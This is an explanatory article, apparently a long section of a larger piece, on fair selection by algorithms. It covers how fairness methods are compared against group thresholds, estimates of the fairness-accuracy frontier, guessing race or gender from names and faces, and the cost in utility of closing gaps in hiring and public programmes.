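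One error is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually ran the threshold method at exact equality, because a simple algorithm exists for that case, while the newer methods only came close to equality. In the worked pool, the threshold method selects 154 qualified people at a gap of zero and 156 at a gap of 4.2 points. A new method that selected 155 at a gap of 4.2 points would therefore be worse than the threshold method, but it would look better if compared with the threshold result at a gap of zero.

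Cruz and Hardt therefore worked out how to set thresholds for approximate fairness. Their relaxed version of equalised odds requires that the true positive rates of any two groups differ by no more than a chosen limit, and likewise their false positive rates. With a limit of 7 percentage points, the top-band selection in the worked pool would pass. Exact equality may force the selector to make some decisions by lottery, but in one of their examples a limit of 5 percentage points makes the lottery unnecessary.

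The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. Suppose a new method selects 152 qualified people at equal selection rates, while applying thresholds to an older model's scores selects 150. The two extra people may be due to better scores rather than to how the new method achieves fairness.

To separate the two, Cruz and Hardt use a step they call unprocessing. They take the fair model's underlying scores and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This turns the fair model into an unconstrained one, which they can compare with other unconstrained models. They can also adjust the thresholds on the same scores to reach any level of fairness. With 200 places to fill, an equivalent step would be to try every split of the places between A and B, fill each group's places from the top of its own ranking, and keep the split that selects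 the largest number of qualified people in the validation data.

### The test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt combined five fairness methods with four standard models: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression.

| Fairness method | What it does | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trains the model as usual | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the data to hide group membership | 4 |
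| Correlation remover | Removes correlations between features and group | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Reweights the data and retrains repeatedly | 4 |
| Grid search | Trains models over a grid of fairness weights | 3 |
| FairGBM | Builds the constraint into gradient boosting | 1 |

They trained each of the 20 pairings 50 times with different random settings, giving 1,000 models per evaluation setting. Five of the 11 evaluation settings used American census survey data from 2018, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment for four racial groups. Another five repeated these tasks with only Black and White people. The last used a survey of 49,075 people to predict heavy use of medical services.

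In each setting they unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate, regardless of its fairness. They then adjusted that model's thresholds to reach each level of fairness, in steps of 0.01, and compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

The single model's curve matched or beat every other model's curve in all 11 settings, within 95% confidence intervals. This is strong evidence that the fairness methods tested gave no better trade-off than thresholds. Two of these methods still seem to have helped by producing better scores. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method trained the most accurate model (the correlation remover twice and grid search once). One possible reason is extra computing, since some of the methods took at least ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

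Some of the 11 settings were easier tests than others. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for moving house and employment already had gaps below one percentage point, which left almost nothing to correct. In the medical survey, the wide confidence intervals could have hidden a modest advantage for another method.

Theory gives a reason to expect the result. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that thresholds are close to optimal for equalised odds when the scores are close to the true chances of success. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do badly, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They think gradient boosting estimates the true chances closely on large tabular datasets.

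### Does the result hold for a fixed number of places?

Cruz and Hardt didn't test methods on images or text, and they measured fairness only by equalised odds. Their models could accept any number of people, so two models with equal accuracy might accept very different numbers, which itself changes the fairness gap. An employer with 200 places therefore needs a test in which every method fills 200 places.

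Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani had already run such a test on four policy problems in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021).

| Problem | People or items in the data | Places | Groups defined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 61,192 | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 4,593 | 500 | Median income |
| Help for pupils likely to drop out, El Salvador | 801,242 | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
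| Help for school fundraising projects, United States | 210,310 | 1,000 | Poverty level |

They measured utility by the share of those selected who turned out to need help, and fairness by the ratio of true positive rates. Without correction, the true positive rates differed by 30% to 100%. Removing the sensitive attribute from the data had no consistent effect, and in the Kansas data it made the models slightly less fair on average. Changing the mix of the training data or constraining the model during training worked only in some settings. Only the two approaches that used a separate threshold for each group consistently closed the gap, and they did so without an appreciable loss of utility.

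Lamba and colleagues also set each group's number of places realistically, using one period's data to choose the numbers, such as 75 and 25 out of 100, and applying them to the next period. They left out the methods in the Fairlearn library because these produce a yes or no for each person instead of a score. If such a method says yes to 800 people and there are 500 places, it doesn't show which 500 to choose. A method can therefore do well in a classification benchmark but be of little use to a selector.

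Four problems are a small sample, but the result agrees with Cruz and Hardt's, even though it was obtained on different data, with a different fairness measure and a fixed number of places. Both results depend on the selector being free to treat groups differently, which American employers using tests are not.

### Newer methods that claim better curves

Papers that propose new methods continue to report better curves for them than for their rivals. *FairRF* (2026) shows how much the best method depends on the measures used. For the risk difference, reweighting the training data for a logistic regression worked best. For the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, a post-processing method applied to random forests worked best. No method clearly won for equal opportunity. The paper's own method did well when utility was measured by accuracy or a related correlation measure. A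 researcher who chose the measures after seeing the results could therefore make any of several methods look best.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also reports better curves than earlier methods, for problems with more than two possible outcomes. In some of its tests, adding a fairness requirement raised accuracy, which the paper attributes to a reduction in bias. A constraint can't raise the highest accuracy possible on a given population. If accuracy on the test data rises, the unconstrained model wasn't the best available, and using it as the baseline is the unequal-models error.

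Sakata and Fukuchi challenge thresholds most directly. Their method first learns a new representation of the data, then adjusts group thresholds exactly as the earlier method FairBayes does. Both methods aim for equal selection rates. The table gives the area under each curve (larger is better), averaged over five runs. The last column divides the difference by its standard error, assuming the two methods' runs were independent.

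| Dataset | GFB | FairBayes | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.726 | 7.9 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.858 | 0.820 | 2.6 |
| Adult (table) | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.6 |
| COMPAS (table) | 0.816 | 0.760 | 1.4 |

The improvement is clear for photographs, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test, but could be chance for the two tables. It must come from better scores, and doesn't show a weakness in thresholds. When the aim is equal selection rates, thresholds on the true chances of success are already optimal, and a new representation can't add information that the original data lacked. An employer could therefore combine a method like this with thresholds, as Sakata and Fukuchi do.

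Some comparisons still use flawed datasets. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of errors in how the data were collected. They also avoided the German bank records because there are only 1,000 of them, they date from 1973 to 1975, and their coding makes it impossible to recover each customer's sex. Sakata and Fukuchi use COMPAS, and *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* uses the German records with gender as the sensitive attribute.

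*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) has a better design because it reports averages and standard deviations over 50 runs and includes an "oracle" that adjusts the model's output using the test outcomes. No real selector could do this, so the oracle's performance is the best that any adjustment of that output could achieve on the test data, though a different model could do better.

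### How far away is the true frontier?

A measured trade-off curve shows only what the tested methods achieved. Wilms and Heitz point out that curves built from a limited class of models can't show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, because it may lie outside that class. Even within one class, a model trained on limited data will fall short of the best model in it.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, revised October 2026) calculates how this shortfall depends on the amount of data. It studies a single linear formula that predicts a numerical outcome for two groups whose features relate to the outcome differently. Each group's error is its average squared error, and unfairness is the difference between the two errors. The designer puts a weight $\lambda$ on one group's error and $1-\lambda$ on the other's. Varying $\lambda$ from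 0 to 1 traces the frontier, as long as each group's own best formula predicts that group at least as well as it predicts the other.

For each $\lambda$, the fitted formula gives a pair of group errors that differs from the pair the designer was aiming for. If the data have no extreme outliers and meet some technical conditions, then with high probability the largest distance between these pairs, over all values of $\lambda$, is at most

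$$C\sum_{g}\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_g}}+\frac{k}{n_g}\right),\qquad k=d+\log(8/\delta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people from group $g$ in the training data, $d$ is the number of features and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. In large samples, four times as much data halves the bound. The smaller group matters most. With 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, adding 100 people to the larger group lowers the main term by about 1%, while adding them to the smaller group lowers it by about 22%.

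This formula shows how fast the shortfall shrinks, but it cannot give an error bar, because $C$ depends on unknown features of the population. The setting also differs from selection, since it has no places to fill and no selection rates, although Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression.

They also found that limited data affects the two groups unevenly. A small mistake in the formula raises the designer's weighted error only slightly, because that error was already at its minimum. But it can change each group's own error much more, lowering one and raising the other. In simulations, formulas meant for either end of the frontier landed closer to the middle. A researcher who looks only at total utility could miss this shift.

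One can also estimate the true frontier directly and measure each method's distance from it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) does this using only each person's group and "soft label", their chance of a positive outcome. If that chance is 80%, accepting the person has a 20% chance of being a mistake and rejecting them has an 80% chance. Averaging the chance of a mistake over everyone's decisions gives the error of any set of thresholds, without training a model or observing outcomes.

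When utility is measured by accuracy and fairness by equal selection rates, Menon and Williamson's rule gives the best cut-offs, which are above 0.5 for the favoured group and below 0.5 for the other group. Sharma and colleagues use one part of the data to estimate the cut-offs and another to estimate the error and the gap between groups. They search for the weight on fairness that produces each gap. They do the same for equal opportunity, with a different formula for the cut-offs.

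The estimates provably approach the true values as the data grow, provided that the soft labels are exact and the chances are spread smoothly. The second condition rules out the worked pool, which has four distinct scores. In the worst case, the guarantee requires about 860,000 soft labels, plus a separate set for the cut-offs, to put the estimated error within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence. If the cut-offs were already known, fewer than 10,000 soft labels would give an ordinary margin of error of one percentage point.

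Sharma and colleagues tested the estimate on simulated data, on photographs that many people had labelled, and on the Adult census data. In nearly every comparison, the estimated error was lower than the error competing methods reached at the same gap, as it should be for an estimate of the best possible result. The main exception was MIFPO, another way of estimating the frontier, which often gave an even lower error for equal selection rates. They explain that MIFPO calculates a different lower bound that even the best possible classifier might not reach.

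On the Adult data, however, the soft labels were the predictions of a logistic regression. If that model is overconfident, say by giving a score of 0.9 to people whose true chance is 0.8, the estimated error for them is 10% instead of 20%, and every real method will seem to fall short of the limit. If the model is calibrated but misses useful information, a better model could beat the estimated limit. The estimate is therefore only as good as the soft labels, and it can be wrong even if it lies below the error of every tested method.

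An employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, when utility means accuracy and fairness means equal selection rates, the employer can still check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put its current rule on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

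They also provide confidence sets for the whole frontier, but these need stronger assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, those selected must be no more likely to succeed than those rejected, and everyone must have had some chance of selection. A strict cut-off violates the second condition. In the worked pool, nobody who scored below 0.8 was selected, so the employer has no outcomes for estimating how those people would have done.

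### A checklist for comparing methods

1. Test every method on the same pool, using people whose records played no part in training or in choosing the settings.
2. Fill the same number of places with each method.
3. Use the same scores for each method. If a method produces its own, adjust thresholds on those scores too.
4. Compare utility at matching levels of fairness, and only where both curves have points.
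5. Show the uncertainty in the difference between methods as well as in each curve.
6. Include group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model as a baseline, even if the law would prevent their use.

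## What happens when group membership has to be guessed?

A selector has to know everyone's group to set group-specific thresholds or to measure a gap between groups. Many selectors don't have this information. American lenders may not discriminate by race, but they generally can't ask applicants about it unless the loan is a mortgage, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Ethnicity is often missing or wrong in hospital records, and most images on the web have no labels. At LinkedIn, only about 6% of American members have answered a voluntary survey about race and ethnicity, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

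### Guessing from names, addresses and faces

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. The estimated probability that a person belongs to race $r$ is

$$\frac{u_r v_r}{\sum_k u_k v_k}.$$

Here $u_r$ is the share of people with the same surname who belong to race $r$, $v_r$ is the share of all members of race $r$ who live in the person's area, and the sum covers every race $k$. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White, and that the area is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all White Americans. Multiplying the two shares for each race gives 6 per 100,000 for Black and 3.5 per 100,000 for White, so the probability that the person is Black is 6/9.5, or 63%.

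The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is only roughly true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Even so, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used such estimates in a series of cases against car lenders that began in 2013. Some versions of the formula also use first names. For photographs, developers use classifiers that guess gender from faces.

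Xin and colleagues tested a version that uses first names against the reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They gave each voter the most probable label, which was correct for 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters. Of the 433,825 Black voters, 140,072 were labelled White. They report 74% accuracy for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

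### When a quota on guessed labels backfires

Suppose the employer in the worked pool has to guess its applicants' groups, and its software gives these results:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Members of B | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The software recognises 90% of group B but only 60% of group A. As a result, 40% of the people it labels B belong to A, while 10% of the people it labels A belong to B.

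To isolate the effect of these errors, suppose that both groups have the same mix of scores. The 200 highest scorers would then include about 120 members of A and 80 of B, so the selection rates would be equal. The employer instead tries to give each group half the places by selecting the 100 highest scorers with each label. Members of B make up 60 of the 100 selected with label B and 10 of the 100 selected with label A, so B gets 70 places instead of 80. The selection rates are now 21.7% for A and 17.5% for B, so a quota meant to help B has put it about 4 percentage points behind A.

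The quota backfired because the software labels too many people B. The original top 200 included 120 people labelled B, so the employer replaced 20 of them with people labelled A, most of whom really were in A.

With the pool's usual scores, trusting the labels would do less harm, but it would not help much. To equalise selection rates between the labelled groups, the employer would have to select 120 people labelled B and 80 labelled A. The true gap would fall only from 12.5 points to about 10, while the employer would measure no gap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that demographic parity for the most probable labels does not generally produce demographic parity for the true groups.

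### Using probabilities instead of labels

Mehrotra and Celis designed a method that never assigns anyone to a group. They start with the problem they would solve if they knew the groups, which is to find the $n$ people with the highest total utility while keeping the number from each group $\ell$ between a lower bound $L_\ell$ and an upper bound $U_\ell$. They then replace each group's actual number with its expected number. If $q_{i\ell}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $\ell$, and $x_i$ is 1 for people selected and 0 for everyone else, the condition becomes

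$$L_\ell - \delta n \;\le\; \sum_i q_{i\ell}\,x_i \;\le\; U_\ell + \delta n,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. In the quota example, each person labelled B counts as 0.6 of a member of B, and each person labelled A counts as 0.1. To expect 100 members of B among the 200 people selected, the employer would take 160 people labelled B and 40 labelled A.

The probability that someone belongs to a group should be based on everything known about them, including their score. With the usual scores, the top band contains 150 members of A and 50 of B, and the software would label 60 of the A members and 45 of the B members as B. Someone labelled B in the top band therefore has only a 43% chance of belonging to B, compared with 60% in the pool as a whole. An employer that used 60% for everyone labelled B would overestimate how many members of B it was selecting.

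Fairness also reduces utility more when group membership is uncertain. With the right probabilities for each band, the best selection with equal expected selection rates contains about 144 qualified people. The employer could select 154 if it knew everyone's group, and 132 if it had only the scores.

Finding the best selection is difficult. Mehrotra and Celis prove that even checking whether any selection meets the conditions is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. They avoid this by letting $x_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. That turns the problem into a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The programme has an optimal solution in which no more people have fractional values than there are groups, and the method rounds those values up to 1. With two groups, it selects at most two people too many. (In the experiments they used random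 rounding instead, but they got similar results when they rounded up.)

If there are $p$ groups, then with probability at least

$$1 - 4p\,e^{-\delta^2 n/3}$$

the selection has at least as much utility as the best one that meets the original bounds for the true groups, and misses each bound by at most $p + 2\delta n$ people. This limits the error in almost every selection, whereas a method that is fair only on average could favour A heavily one day and B the next.

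However, the guarantee is weak unless there are very many places. With 100 places and two groups, the guaranteed probability is above zero only if $\delta$ is greater than 0.25, which allows an error of more than 50 places. Limiting the error to about 5% of the places with 95% confidence would require about 24,000 places. The actual error should usually be much smaller than the guarantee allows. If the probabilities are accurate and people's memberships are independent, the number of members of B among 200 people selected has a standard error of at most about 7.

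The utility guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The method can match the utility of the best fair selection partly because it is allowed to violate the group bounds slightly and select a few extra people.

### From no constraint to the exact target

In their experiments, Mehrotra and Celis set the lower bounds to zero and used one parameter, $\alpha$, to control all the upper bounds. If group $\ell$ has a target share $t_\ell$ of the places, its upper bound is

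$$U_\ell = n(1-\alpha) + n\,\alpha\,t_\ell.$$

With 200 places in the worked pool, this gives:

| $\alpha$ | Either group, equal-representation target | Group A, proportional target | Group B, proportional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 160 | 140 |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 80 |

At $\alpha = 0$, any group may fill every place, so there is no constraint. At $\alpha = 1$, the upper bounds add up to 200, so each group must meet its target. For values in between, the effect depends on the pool. The top-band selection contains 150 members of A, so with a proportional target and known groups, raising $\alpha$ has no effect until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.625.

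### Four experiments

Mehrotra and Celis compared their method with selecting the highest scorers and with two methods that treat each person's most probable label as correct. One applies the upper bounds to the labels, and the other subtracts a penalty when the labels depart from the target. They also tested a simpler version of their own method, which gives everyone with the same label the same probabilities. The table shows F, generally under the strictest constraint. F runs from 0 (least fair) to 1 (most fair).

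| Test | Highest scorers | Trusting the labels | Same probabilities for each label | Individual probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with uneven errors | 0.81 | Below 0.7 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Simulated hiring with random labels | 0.74 | 0.82 to 0.87 | About 0.74 | Above 0.94 |
| Surnames | 0.28 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Image search | 0.48 | Between 0.48 and 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

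The simulation with uneven errors had 500 candidates, 40% of them from a minority, competing for 100 places. Utilities had the same distribution in both groups, and the target was equal representation. About 40% of the people labelled as minority members belonged to the majority, and about 10% of those labelled as majority members belonged to the minority. These error rates match the quota example above, which shows why trusting the labels lowered F over the 500 trials. F is 0.80 for a 60 to 40 split and 0.70 for a 65 to 35 split. The better methods didn't reach an F of 1 because of chance. Even if they select 50 minority members on average, the actual number varies by four or five from trial to trial, which keeps the average F to about 0.93.

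In the hiring simulation, Black candidates had unfairly low scores. The researchers selected 100 of 2,000 people, aiming for proportional representation, and changed each candidate's recorded race with a probability ranging from 0 to 50%. With no errors, all the methods had an F of at least 0.94. At 50%, the recorded race was no better than a coin toss, but the version with individual probabilities still had an F above 0.94 because the scores contained information about race. That version had to favour people with low scores, and its utility fell as the errors increased.

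The surname test used 1,000 names drawn from the 2010 US census. Each person was randomly assigned one of four races, using the racial proportions for their surname, and then an income from the distribution for families of that race. Income served as utility, and the target was to give each race 25 of the 100 places. Using each person's race probabilities gave the best trade-off between fairness and utility, but the methods lost up to 33% of the utility.

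The loss was large because selecting the highest incomes gave far from equal representation. Without a constraint, some races filled only about 7% of the places, so their numbers had to rise almost fourfold. Average family income ranged from $70,504 for Black families to $118,421 for Asian and Pacific Islander families. Small groups add to the loss. If a race made up 5% of the 1,000 candidates, giving it 25 places would mean selecting half its members, when only a tenth of the whole pool could be selected. A proportional target would have required much smaller changes.

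The probabilities in this test came from surnames alone. Among people with the same surname, those with high incomes are more likely to belong to a richer group, so the method probably overestimated how many people it was selecting from the poorer groups. This may be one reason F stopped at 0.89.

The image test used Google results for 96 occupations. A classifier guessed gender from faces, and the researchers kept the 41 occupations in which at least 80% of the images showed the same gender. They selected 100 images from 500, giving higher utility to images that Google ranked higher, and aimed for half to show the occupation's less common gender. An F of 0.48 means a split of about 76 to 24, and 0.86 means about 57 to 43. They had calibrated the classifier on all 96 occupations, so its probabilities were inaccurate for these 41. The improvement shows that the method can help even when its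 main assumption, that the probabilities are accurate, fails.

### Wrong probabilities and shared errors

*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) extended the approach to rankings and showed how wrong such probabilities can be. In the same image data, more than 75% of the images with an estimated 25% to 50% chance of showing a man did show one. In a list of chess players, only 31% of those whom name-based software estimated to have a more than 75% chance of being non-White men actually were.

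They then ranked 25 items from pools of 500 and scored fairness from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of the list. On simulated data with accurate probabilities, an adaptation of the 2021 method scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for their new method. Label-based methods, which treated the labels as correct and applied strict quotas, scored at most 0.68. On the images, the adapted method scored only 0.70, while the label-based methods scored up to 0.77 and the new method 0.81. On the chess data, the adapted method scored at most 0.53, compared with about 0.61 for the label-based methods.

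Inaccurate group probabilities may explain part of this reversal, but the adapted method was also at a disadvantage because it balanced the 25 items as a set and then sorted them by utility, while the measure also included the balance in the top five, the top ten and so on. The result is a reason to be cautious about using a set-selection method for rankings, but it doesn't show that the method selects unfair sets.

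The assumption of independence matters because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose an employer selects 200 people who each have a 50% chance of belonging to B. If their memberships are independent, the number from B has a standard error of about 7. If the 200 consist of 20 families of ten, and everyone in a family belongs to the same group, the standard error rises to about 22. A classifier that consistently misclassifies a certain type of face in the same way also makes errors that don't cancel out.

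Both assumptions hold when someone adds errors on purpose. To protect privacy, LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of its members' survey answers before analysing them. It therefore knows the error rate exactly, and one person's error is unrelated to another's.

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) advise developers not to use guessed groups for fair ranking unless the guesses are extremely accurate. They ran a LinkedIn fair-ranking algorithm on group labels from several name and face classifiers, using data on chess players, startup founders and equestrians. With one name classifier, the algorithm's chess ranking was less fair than the original. The classifier had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White, so places meant for Hispanic men went to others and Hispanic men ended up with less representation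 than before the correction.

This is strong evidence against treating guesses as facts, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't test methods that use probabilities. They object to such methods because fairness on average isn't enough when the stakes are high, as in hiring. Mehrotra and Celis share that concern and designed their guarantee to limit the error in each selection, but for a shortlist of 100 the limit is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can remove the problem. In the worst case, the unavoidable proportional error in equal representation falls only as fast as the square root of the number of places grows, so halving it takes four times as many places.

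### Measuring a gap with guessed groups

Guessed labels also distort audits. In the worked pool, the top-band selection would include 105 of the 600 people labelled B (17.5%) and 95 of the 400 labelled A (23.75%). The measured gap is 6.25 points, half the true gap. Xin and colleagues show that, in general, the result for a labelled group is the average of the results for the true groups within it, weighted by their numbers. For the people labelled B, that is $0.6 \times 12.5\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 17.5\%$.

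Auditors can avoid labels by counting each person towards every group in proportion to the probabilities. In this pool, that makes the estimate worse. Counting everyone labelled B as 0.6 of a member of B, and everyone labelled A as 0.1, gives a measured gap of only 3.1 points. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out that this method assumes race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded facts. That is false here, because among the people labelled B, members of A are twice as likely to win a place as members of B.

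An auditor who knew the software's error rates could recover the true selection rates, $a$ and $b$, from two equations:

$$0.4a + 0.6b = 17.5\%, \qquad 0.9a + 0.1b = 23.75\%.$$

The solution is $a = 25\%$ and $b = 12.5\%$. But this works only if, within each true group, the software's errors are unrelated to who wins a place.

There is a connection in the North Carolina data, where Xin and colleagues matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in the same postcode. By reported race, Black voters' average monthly premium was $2.66 higher than White voters'. If guessing race had only mixed the groups at random, the researchers calculate that the measured gap would have shrunk to $1.71. Guessed race instead raised it to $3.42. A likely reason is that the software identifies Black voters more easily in areas with many Black residents, where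 premiums also tend to be higher. Adjusting for age, gender and local economic conditions reduced both gaps, but the one based on guessed race was still larger, at $2.27 compared with $1.74. The effect may be smaller in hiring, where an applicant's address doesn't usually affect the outcome so directly.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* proposes a correction, BIRDiE, that makes a different assumption. According to Xin and colleagues, it requires surnames to be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption would fail if recruiters reacted to the names themselves.

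Without assumptions of this kind, an auditor may learn very little from the data. Even if an auditor of the worked pool knows how the labels correspond to the groups overall, and how many people with each label won a place, the gap could be anywhere between 33 points in A's favour and 27 points in B's. Reporting the whole range is more honest than giving one number that depends on an untested assumption.

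Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn measures fairness by race. One team holds each member's race probabilities, and another holds the results of the system under test. The teams combine these data in encrypted form, so that neither sees a member's identity, race probabilities and results together. LinkedIn weights members by their race probabilities and deletes the individual data afterwards. It found no statistically significant racial bias in tests of two ranking systems.

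This is weak evidence that the systems are fair. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that vague probabilities shrink measured gaps towards zero, and that their confidence intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the probabilities. LinkedIn also hasn't adjusted the census estimates to fit its own members. Encryption protects privacy but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

### Avoiding the guess

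A selector can reduce gaps without any group data by adding randomness. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) found that randomised rankings did well on an attribute unavailable to the algorithm, compared with methods that balanced a different attribute. But in the worked pool, closing the gap by replacing the top-band selection with a lottery would lose 80 qualified people, compared with six if the employer knew everyone's group.

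Asking people directly is usually better. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls self-reported data the gold standard for race and ethnicity in health care. Even a modest sample of self-reports can show how often the software is wrong for each group, but the sample has to represent the whole pool, which is difficult with a voluntary survey. Ghosh and colleagues add that self-reports aren't always the right measure. Airbnb, for example, uses perceived race to study whether hosts discriminate, because hosts react to what they think a guest's race is.

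If some labels are still missing, an audit should show how much that affects its conclusions. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares audits with missing and complete labels, as well as pairs of audits with complete labels that differ only in their random settings. Suppose removing labels changes the recommended method in 20% of runs. If changing only the random settings does so almost as often, the missing labels aren't the main problem.

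## How much utility does a smaller gap cost in practice?

In the worked example, equal selection rates lower the expected number of qualified people selected from 160 to 154, a loss of just under 4%. Estimates from real records and realistic models range from no detectable loss to a loss of about two-thirds. The estimated 9% rise in violent crime in Broward County and the 33% loss in the surname test fall within this range.

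In the worked pool, the loss is 7.5% of the utility that the scores add over a lottery. Losses expressed this way are easier to compare across studies.

### Public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) uses the same four problems as Lamba and colleagues' comparison of methods. In one, Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people every four months. The candidates were residents with a history of mental health need who had left jail in the past three years, and the model ranked them by their risk of returning to jail within a year.

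As in that comparison, fairness is the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, a version of equal opportunity, and utility is precision, the share of people on the list who turn out to be in need.

To adjust the list, they go down each group's ranking in an earlier period and record the share of that group's people in need reached at each point. They merge the rankings in order of this share and take the first 500 people. The number taken from each group sets its number of places in a later period, which they fill with the group's highest scorers. They repeat the test over five to ten periods for each problem.

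Before the adjustment, white people in need in Kansas were at least 40% more likely than Black people in need to be on the list, and in some periods twice as likely. Afterwards, the two groups were almost equally likely to be on it. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems, and no change was statistically significant. In an initial test on one Kansas period, the average change across all models was 0.06 percentage points, less than one person in 500.

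A loss of one point would still matter to some people. In El Salvador, the list of 10,000 pupils would include 100 fewer who would otherwise have dropped out. The model there roughly doubled the 25% expected from a lottery, so one point is about 4% of its gain over a lottery. In Kansas, where the model found more than four times the 12% expected from a lottery, one point is about 2% of the gain. The tests cover too few periods to rule out losses of this size, but they make a large loss unlikely.

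Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small loss of utility, but they tested neither directly. One is that when there are few places, many people on both sides of the cut-off are in need, so swapping some of them has little effect on utility. The other is that the models predicted about equally well for each group.

The worked pool shows how the first explanation could operate. With 200 places, equal opportunity doesn't reduce utility. With 600, selecting the highest scorers includes 90% of the qualified people in group A and 70% of those in group B. To bring both rates to 80%, the employer has to move 100 places from people with a 0.3 chance of success to people with a 0.1 chance, and so selects 320 qualified people instead of 340. In the Kansas data, however, precision was about the same with and without the adjustment at every list size the researchers tried.

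The choice of metric may also have helped, because equal opportunity lets a group with more need take more places, whereas equal selection rates would not. The study didn't measure how much utility equal selection rates would lose. Its definition of need is also imperfect, because a jail booking depends partly on whom the police arrest.

### Employment tests

Psychologists who design hiring tests have long reported a much harder trade-off. Cognitive tests help predict job performance, but in the American data these psychologists use, Black applicants score about one standard deviation lower on average than White applicants. Employers often combine cognitive tests with tests that have smaller gaps, and the weights they choose affect both the quality of the people hired and the selection-rate ratio.

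De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, worked out the best weights for a set of tests at each level of fairness. In their example, 75% of applicants are White and 25% are Black, and the employer has places for 15% of all applicants. The employer uses a cognitive test, a structured interview, a measure of conscientiousness and a questionnaire about the applicant's background (biodata). The figures for how well each test predicts performance and how much the groups differ on it come mostly from reviews of earlier research.

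If the weights are $w_j$, the group differences on each test are $d_j$ and the correlations between tests are $r_{jk}$, the groups' average combined scores differ by

$$d = \frac{\sum_j w_j d_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k r_{jk}}}$$

standard deviations. The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group. With one cut-off for everybody, set $c$ standard deviations above the White average, the selection rates are $1-\Phi(c)$ for White applicants and $1-\Phi(c+d)$ for Black applicants, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The weights that best predict performance give $d \approx 0.70$. Filling 15% of places then puts $c$ at about 0.91, with selection rates of about 18% and 5%.

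The table shows six points on their frontier. Performance is in standard deviations, on a scale where a lottery would score about zero. The risk differences follow from the ratios and the 15% overall selection rate.

| Selection-rate ratio | Risk difference | Average performance of those hired | Loss | Weight on cognitive test | Weight on conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12.7 points | 0.78 | | 0.28 | 0.12 |
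| 0.48 | 9.0 points | 0.74 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.59 | 6.9 points | 0.70 | 10% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 4.9 points | 0.61 | 22% | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 points | 0.47 | 40% | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.87 | 2.0 points | 0.35 | 55% | 0 | 1 |

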